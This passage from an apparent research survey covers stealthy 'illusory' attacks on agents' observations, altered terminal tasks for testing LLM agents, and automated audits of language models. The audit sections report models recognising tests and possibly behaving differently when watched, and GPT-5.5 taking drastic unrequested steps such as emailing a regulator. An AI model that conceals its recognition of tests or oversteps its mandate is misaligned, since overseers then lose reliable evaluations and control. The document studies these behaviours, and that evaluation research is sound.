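If the divergence is zero, an observer who sees only these runs can do no better than guess, no matter how many runs there are. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a *perfect illusory attack*. Individual observations in such an attack can be false as long as the whole stream looks ordinary.

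The paper's simplest example has two states. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions, and only the action that suits the state earns a reward. The reported returns are consistent with a reward of 2 in state A and ½ in state B, so an undisturbed agent earns 1 on average.

An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward to 0. But the agent then sees state A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and a careful observer will notice. A perfect illusory attack reports B whenever the true state is A, and reports A or B with equal probability when the true state is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would without an attack. It acts correctly only when the adversary truthfully reports B, which happens a third of the time,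 so its expected reward is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Other attacks fall between these two, on a frontier that trades damage against detectability instead of naturalness. The last column of the table shows roughly how many observations someone who knows the attack would need to move from even odds to 100 to 1 odds that it is happening.

| How often the adversary reports A when the truth is B | Agent's average reward | Divergence | Observations needed |
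|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 75% | 0.08 | 0.06 | about 80 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.23 | about 20 |

The paper puts the divergence of the strongest attack at about 0.11, but its own definition gives (1/3) ln 2, or 0.23.

An agent that sees its reward would detect even the perfect attack, because the reward drops from 1 to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent receives no separate reward signal during the attack.

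The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. RIGID puts the adversarial distribution first, while this definition puts the ordinary one first. Suppose 1% of attacked runs contain something that never happens in ordinary use, and the rest follow the ordinary distribution. The divergence is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, even though any one of those unusual runs proves interference. In RIGID's order, it would be infinite. A small $\epsilon$ therefore doesn't rule out an occasional run that reveals the attack, while $\epsilon=0$ does.

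### What agents and people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their illusory attacks on agents in four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, holding a pendulum upright, and moving each of two simple figures forward. They used a detector trained on ordinary runs to flag anomalies, and set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary runs. They compared the illusory attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier kind of attack that limits only the size of the change. The table shows the agent's average reward in each task.

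| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 500 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |
| Runs the detector flagged | about 3% | 96–100% | 0–4% | about 3% |

Avoiding detection reduced the damage in every task, though hardly at all for the cart and pole. In the pendulum task, the perfect attack did more damage than the learned one despite its stricter rule. This was possible because only the learned attack had to keep its changes small. The perfect attack showed the agent a mirror image of the true starting position and then simulated what would follow from it, so the sequence of observations obeyed the laws of motion even though every one could be far from the truth.

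The low detection rates partly reflect how the researchers tuned the learned attacks. They adjusted the permitted divergence to the sensitivity of the detector they later used to evaluate the attacks, so a different detector might catch more of them. The detector flagged none of the 1,000 attacked HalfCheetah runs, while a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would produce about 31 alarms in 1,000 ordinary runs. An observer could treat the missing alarms as evidence of an attack, just as a typicality test rejects noise that is too weak.

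Ten graduate students also watched a video of each system, the cart and the pendulum, behaving normally, then judged whether each of several short clips showed the same system. They marked 81% of the SA-MDP clips as different, but only 32% of the illusory clips and 34% of the untouched ones. The test had only ten participants and the cart clips lasted only ten frames, so it doesn't prove that the illusory clips looked as normal as the untouched ones.

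### Noticing a change and noticing a test

A software agent may need to notice that something is odd in order to do its job. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, test language-model agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Their program, AGNI, keeps the task the same but changes the computer so that the usual approach fails. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every stage:

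1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. If no attempt succeeds, AGNI drops the task.
2. AGNI lists the assumptions behind the attempts, for example that a folder is writable, and proposes changes that would break them.
3. It builds each change and writes an adapted solution. It keeps the change only if the adapted solution works and the original one fails.
4. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times and must succeed at least once.
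5. AGNI reads these attempts. It rejects the change if a successful attempt didn't have to adapt, or if any attempt cheated.

One task is to count the error messages in a set of log files. In the changed version, the files store the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. One agent questioned the count of zero, inspected the files and decoded them. Another repeated the search and reported that there were no errors.

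Singh and colleagues tested seven models on the original and changed versions of three collections of tasks. The changes lowered average success from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Success on the original tasks didn't reliably predict success on the changed ones. In the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%. AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a known solution, so these figures don't show how much an average software update would lower success.

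GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of attempts at the changed tasks in the first collection, but GPT-5.5 found a way round the obstacle in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. When the instructions described the change in advance, the models recovered an average of 72% of their lost success.

The test depends on the agent noticing the change. The result is misleading if the agent concludes that somebody made the change to test it, because the agent may then work more carefully than usual. Singh and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

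### Two scales of realism

They did rate how realistic the changes were, on two scales from 1 to 5. *Occurrence plausibility* measures whether the condition could arise in real use, and *realisation fidelity* measures how faithfully the altered computer reproduces it. A change can score high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a company's security policy could plausibly block a common command, but a fake command that rejects only the exact line the agent is likely to type would imitate that policy crudely. An agent that opened the fake command's file would see at once that the obstacle was artificial.

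The table shows how many of the 345 changes received each rating.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence plausibility | 0 | 10 | 86 | 222 | 27 |
| Realisation fidelity | 0 | 1 | 43 | 105 | 196 |

GPT-5.5 invented and built the changes, and it also gave all these ratings, one per change. A model may rate its own ideas as plausible for the same reasons it generated them, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. The ratings therefore show only that GPT-5.5 rated most of the changes as realistic.

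Singh and colleagues used the ratings to assemble varied test sets but don't report success rates for each level of realism, so it is unknown whether agents fail mostly on the contrived changes or just as often on the realistic ones. Grouping the existing results by rating would answer this, at least by GPT-5.5's standards of realism, and give a rough natural-adversarial frontier for each agent.

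### How often models recognise an audit

Developers also test whether language models deceive users, sabotage work or otherwise misbehave. In an automated audit, one model, the *auditor*, creates a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and the output of any software. The tested model responds, and a third model scores its behaviour. Petri, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic, works this way.

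Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, summarise earlier reports on how often models detect such audits. Kirk and others at the UK AI Security Institute found that some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. Kissane and others at Anthropic showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and the models rated the audit as less realistic 95% of the time.

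Voiced suspicion probably understates how often a model recognises a test, because a model can suspect one without mentioning it. The paired comparison probably overstates it, because the model is asked directly to look for signs of a test, which it may not do unprompted. Ahlqvist and colleagues, who include researchers from both organisations, used both measures. They call the share of pairs in which the audit looks more realistic the *realism win rate*.

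To make the audits look more like real use, the researchers let a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's actions before the auditor took it. The auditor revised the action, and the copy chose the more realistic version. In one experiment, every action went through 11 such rounds. The table compares the results with ordinary Petri audits of three Claude models. The last two columns are average scores from a judge model, rescaled to 0–100.

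| Tested model | Realism win rate | Voiced suspicion | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 24 → 2 | 23 → 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13 → 2 | 10 → 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 19 → under 1 | 14 → 16 |

Models almost stopped saying they suspected a test, but Opus 4.7 still picked out the audit in 89% of pairs. A model that stops mentioning tests may therefore still be able to recognise them. Haiku 4.5 mistook the audit for the real conversation in 83% of pairs. If it couldn't distinguish them, that figure would be 50%, so it still separates the two fairly well but reverses the labels.

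The win rate may also overstate how well the method works, because copies of the same model guided the revisions and judged the result. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked the suspicion scores against human labels on 65 transcripts, but they didn't check the other judgements this way. They note that the method gives the tested model some influence over its own test, which a model could in principle abuse, though they saw no sign of this.

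### Did realism change the behaviour?

The Claude models behaved worse in the more realistic audits, although the difference for Opus 4.7 was within the margin of error. The experiment can't establish whether they had behaved better in the less realistic audits because they suspected a test, since the revisions changed what happened in the audits as well as how realistic they looked.

A second experiment with 149 scenarios and four models shows why. Concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's score in the ordinary audits came from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. That situation never arose in the realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 mostly refused harmful requests that were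 made openly in the ordinary audits, but went along when the harm was hidden in routine work in the realistic versions. Both models may have behaved differently simply because the situations were different.

Results from Google DeepMind point in the opposite direction but have the same ambiguity. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, Lindner and others made their audits of Gemini agents more realistic and also removed some of the nudges to misbehave. Measured sabotage fell to almost zero, but having fewer nudges could explain that even if the agents recognized the tests just as often.

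To isolate the effect of recognition, a tester would have to keep the request and the events the same and vary only the details that reveal the test, such as an obviously invented company name. If the model's behaviour changed along with its suspicion, recognition would be a much more likely cause.

### Realism against misbehaviour

Auditors face the same trade-off as people who test robots and cars. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that used roughly the same amount of computing, in which the auditor got 235 turns instead of 30 and could go back and try other approaches. The simpler method typically produced five to nine versions of each audit. For all three models in this comparison, the version with the most concerning behaviour scored higher than the audit from their method but was far less realistic. Some of the higher score comes from picking the highest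 of several noisy results.

They prefer the longer search for provoking as much misbehaviour as possible, since current models rarely seem to adjust their behaviour to a test. They recommend the realistic audits if a tester suspects that a model does adjust its behaviour.

### Where the clues come from

A model can detect an audit because the simulation is poor or because the task itself is implausible. Souly and others at the UK AI Security Institute drew this distinction, which roughly matches the two realism scales for terminal agents. A badly imitated file system could reveal the test, as could an unguarded chance for the model to copy itself to another computer, which is unlikely to arise in ordinary work.

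Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to remove the clues in the simulation with a tool called DISH, which runs the tested model inside the coding software that its real users have. In coding audits, this raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant. The models voiced suspicion about as much as before, perhaps because the scenarios still contained temptations that rarely occur in real coding sessions.

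They then removed the unusual tasks as well, by starting audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions. Neither DISH nor the critic's revisions alone raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 above 20% against the original session. Both transcripts had the same task, so the remaining clues must have come from the simulation.

Some researchers avoid simulating the whole conversation by continuing a real one. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that OpenAI gave new models the openings of anonymised user conversations, and that the models suspected a test about as often as they do in real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies the idea to public coding sessions in which nothing had gone wrong. It also describes LURE, which replays a real session and adds one request at the end to test the model's behaviour. A replay can only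 begin from a situation that somebody has recorded. To test a rarer one, the tester has to add the unusual part, which may reveal the test to the model.

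## Does robustness to worst-case noise carry over to natural variation?

The standard defence against small worst-case changes is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks a network while it learns and trains it on the results. For an image classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

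At each step, the program looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ to each picture within the limit $\epsilon$, then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the altered picture. The attack adapts as the network improves.

Retraining on plausible failures helped the itch-scratching robot, SAGE's drivers and the policies tested with Q-DEG, at least against similar failures. But finding those failures required a simulator and long searches, while generating pixel noise takes little computation and no reference data. If training on noise also protected a policy against rain or a knocked camera, developers could skip most of that work.

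### Noise training for game-playing agents

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Such an agent estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ on screen $s$ and picks the action with the highest value. No label gives the right action, so a training method called SA-DDQN penalises changes of mind instead. Let $a^*$ be the agent's choice on the unaltered screen and $B(s)$ the set of screens within the pixel limit. The penalty is

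$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

For example, suppose the agent values moving left at 5 and right at 4.5. If some permitted change lowers left to 4.8 and raises right to 5.2, the penalty is at least 0.4. Training reduces this penalty until left leads by at least $c$ under every permitted change. A second method, RADIAL, calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's value and penalises overlap between different actions' ranges.

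Korkmaz compared both kinds of agent with ordinary ones after simple changes to the screen. In the game BankHeist, these included a rotation of 1.4° and a shift of one pixel in each direction. The damage measure is the share of the achievable score that the agent loses:

$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{unaltered}}-\text{score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{score}_{\text{unaltered}}-\text{score}_{\text{minimum}}}$$

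In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a drop from 21 to −20.6 is an impact of 41.6/42, or 0.99. The table shows the results for BankHeist.

| Change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
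| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 |

This table doesn't support Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. Performance collapses for nearly every agent. The one clear exception is SA-DDQN, which is barely affected by a blur that ruins the other two agents' performance. In Pong, too, both adversarially trained agents perform slightly better than the ordinary one under blur. Korkmaz chose the strength of each change in tests on ordinary agents and reused those settings, which were too harsh to separate the agents.

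In a second experiment, which varied the strength of the changes, the ordinary agent handled mild changes better than the adversarially trained agent. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness destroyed the adversarially trained agent's play but hardly affected the ordinary agent's. Korkmaz reports the same pattern over a wide range of other settings.

A brightness shift may lie outside the changes that the agents trained on. Attacks on Atari agents often have a tight limit, such as 1 step out of 255 in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025). Training within that limit guarantees nothing about a shift of 3.1 steps. This would explain why the protection ends, but not why the agent does worse than one without protection. Korkmaz suggests that noise training protects agents against fine-grained patterns but makes them more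 vulnerable to coarse ones, and shows that the attacks and the simple changes affect different spatial frequencies. That difference is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't establish the cause.

These changes are "natural" only in the sense that nobody computed them from the agent's network. A game emulator never rotates its own screen. Other papers on robust agents use the word differently. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning*, "natural" rewards are those an agent earns without any attack, so a high natural reward in that paper doesn't show whether the agent can handle rain or blur.

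Even robustness to noise is easy to overstate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that train the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak attacker against another. They therefore used 2,328 attackers per policy, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier studies.

### Matching the damage first

A fair comparison of noise with natural changes needs a common scale. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted adversarial noise and six natural changes until each lowered an ordinary image classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points. The natural changes were: elastic distortion, wavy distortion, a large dot covering part of the picture, random noise, altered colour saturation and blur. They then trained classifiers, each on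 ordinary pictures plus one kind of altered picture, using five datasets of birds, cars, animals and other objects.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures in four of the five datasets. It also made the natural changes more harmful, and in some cases, such as when a dot covered part of a bird, it doubled the accuracy loss. Training on natural changes helped against both those changes and adversarial noise. It eliminated the loss from adversarial noise on the bird and car pictures, and cut it from 10 points to 2 or 3 on two other datasets. The two distortions and the dot gave the broadest protection, while random noise gave the least.

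The finding that natural training protects against attacks is less certain than the finding that noise training fails on natural changes. Gulshad and colleagues' worst-case attack lowered accuracy by only 10 points, which is very weak compared with the attack that left Salvatore and colleagues' network with no right answers. Gulshad and colleagues also don't say whether they computed new attacks for each retrained classifier. If they reused attacks designed for the original, some of the recovery may only mean that those attacks work less well on a different classifier.

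Training against worst-case noise can harm some kinds of natural robustness while improving others. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained classifiers against increasingly strong noise attacks on three image datasets. As the classifiers became more resistant to noise, they got worse at handling rotated and shifted pictures but better at handling small local distortions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on an object's overall shape.

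### When a small change should matter

Adversarial training assumes that a small change never alters the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues test that assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They changed 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3, and people read the result as a 5.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier never to change its answer on this picture when up to 25 pixels change. The classifier then has to mislabel the new 5 as a 3. Lowering the limit to 15 pixels lets the classifier recognise the 5, but doesn't protect it against 30 stray specks in a corner, which leave the digit a 3. No single limit handles both pictures, because turning the 3 into a 5 changes fewer pixels than adding the specks does.

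Tramèr and colleagues call the two mistakes *excessive sensitivity*, where the classifier changes an answer that should stay the same, and *excessive invariance*, where it keeps an answer that should change. A measure of distance would avoid the conflict if it always placed pictures with the same right answer closer together than pictures with different right answers. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest known example.

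To see how often the problem arises, they altered digits both automatically and by hand, limiting how much each pixel could change, and asked 40 people to label the results. With a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and editing by hand changed it for 88%. On the automatically altered digits that people labeled differently, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Five networks designed to resist attacks agreed only 8% to 27% of the time, although some were not designed for changes this large.

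One network came with a valid mathematical proof that it would keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change within the 0.4 limit. It did keep the original label on 96% of 100 automatically altered digits. But people gave many of the altered digits a different label, so the network's labels matched theirs on only 63%. On 50 digits altered by hand, the labels matched on 12%.

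Training with a small noise limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Networks trained with limits below 0.1, too small to turn one digit into another, were still more prone to excessive invariance than the undefended network. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than the undefended network.

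For a driving policy, the equivalent of the 20 pixels might be a distant pedestrian, who takes up a tiny part of the picture but changes what the car should do. Excessive invariance could therefore cause natural failures. It can't directly explain the Atari results, though, because a brighter screen doesn't change the right move. The agent reacted to a change in brightness that it should have ignored, which is excessive sensitivity.

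### Which cue the noise weakens

Noise training can also change which cues a network relies on. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a classifier that has one reliable cue and one that only tends to accompany the right answer. In a common example, most waterbirds in a set of bird photographs appear in front of water. The classifier can use the bird's shape or the background, but only the shape is still useful when a duck is photographed in a field.

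As a simplified example, suppose the shape gives evidence of strength 2, the background gives evidence of strength 1, and worst-case noise can weaken each by 0.5. The shape loses a quarter of its strength and the background loses half, so a classifier trained on the noisy pictures relies more on shape and will do better with the duck in the field. If the strengths are reversed, the shape loses half its strength and the background loses a quarter, so the classifier relies more on the background.

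Wang and colleagues found that when the background was moderately linked to the kind of bird, noise limited in this way improved robustness over a wide range of strengths. When the link was very strong, the noise still helped if the reliable cue was easy enough to learn. They tested the theory on artificial data with two cues, so the results show how noise training can help or harm, but we can't use them to predict which will happen with a real camera.

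### Worst-case training with realistic changes

A developer can keep the worst-case search and replace the noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on models of natural variation, which can be learned from data. If $G(x,z)$ is a network that adds weather to picture $x$ and the numbers $z$ control how the weather looks, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}L(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\,y)\Big]$$

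The search is now for the most confusing rain rather than the most confusing pixel pattern. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on small pictures of traffic signs. The table shows accuracy in the heaviest rain, averaged over five training runs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | 57.9% |
| Worst-case pixel noise | 54.0% |
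| Random weather, up to heavy | 59.2% |
| Worst-case weather, up to heavy | 62.8% |
| Random weather, mild | 66.1% |
| Worst-case weather, mild | 70.2% |

Training on pixel noise made the classifier slightly worse than no protection, while the worst-case search helped once it was limited to weather. Surprisingly, training on mild weather prepared the classifier for heavy rain better than training on heavy weather did. In heavy snow, random weather worked as well as worst-case weather, so the search isn't always worth the extra computation. The weather model also included information about rain and snow that the noise method lacked. The classifier had only four layers, and larger classifiers may behave differently.

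In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on a current robot policy. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model, and measured its success on LIBERO's household tasks under 17 changes to its camera images, instructions, surroundings and movements. They trained one version on worst-case errors in its own movements and several others on altered inputs. For some of these, the program drew the changes at random. For the others, it chose changes by how much they had raised the training loss, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried, and the training also included a little worst-case pixel noise.

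| Training | Average of 17 changes | Biased movements | Dead pixels | Shifted image | Altered colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.6% | 23.0% | 20.8% | 74.6% | 61.7% |
| Worst-case movement errors | 64.8% | 44.9% | 40.8% | 63.2% | 53.9% |
| Random inputs | 61.8% | 27.6% | 54.5% | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| Harmful inputs | 71.7% | 37.0% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 58.7% |
| Harmful inputs and movement errors | 76.6% | 42.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 69.5% |

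Training on movement errors alone improved the policy's performance with dead pixels, which weren't part of that training, but worsened it with shifted images and altered colours. The full method improved success under all 17 changes and lowered it by only half a point on unaltered tasks. Choosing harmful inputs worked much better than drawing inputs at random, although the added pixel noise may account for part of that difference.

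Much of the gain came from changes the policy had trained on. Under external pushes, which it had not trained on, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. On a real robot arm with 100 demonstrations of one task, the full method succeeded in 95.0% of disturbed trials, against 65.0% for the original policy. Guo and colleagues didn't score the changes for naturalness, and some, such as a new lamp or a reworded instruction, are far more ordinary than others.

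Two other recent papers are consistent with this. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that vision-language-action models with more varied training data withstood many kinds of change better, though those models also differed in other ways. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training from the start of a large image-and-text model's training and reports that the model resisted attacks much better while keeping its ability to handle new tasks. Adversarial training may therefore not have to reduce ordinary accuracy, as it did in older studies, but keeping that accuracy doesn't show that a model can cope with natural changes such as rain.

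The evidence now favours training on the worst of a set of realistic changes. Training on pixel noise alone is unreliable, since it has improved performance under some natural changes and reduced it under others. The question is still partly open for current robot policies because Guo and colleagues didn't test a policy trained only on pixel noise.

### When two frontiers cross

If one kind of training protects against strange inputs and another against ordinary ones, neither policy has to be better at every level of naturalness. The invented numbers in this table show the worst damage a search finds for each policy among test cases with at least the stated naturalness.

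| Minimum naturalness | Policy trained on noise | Policy trained on realistic changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The policy trained on realistic changes is damaged less at a naturalness of 0.7 and above, and the policy trained on noise is damaged less at 0.5 and below. If damage changes linearly between 0.5 and 0.7, the two policies are damaged equally at 0.55.

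The area under each frontier does not show that the two frontiers cross. Measured as the region that the listed points dominate, the area is about 0.30 for the policy trained on noise and 0.35 for the other, so a developer who compared only the areas would choose the policy trained on noise. In a hospital where patients rarely do anything with a naturalness below 0.7, that policy could do up to twice as much damage as the alternative. The policy trained on noise would be the better choice if the robot worked in a public place where people deliberately tried to confuse it.
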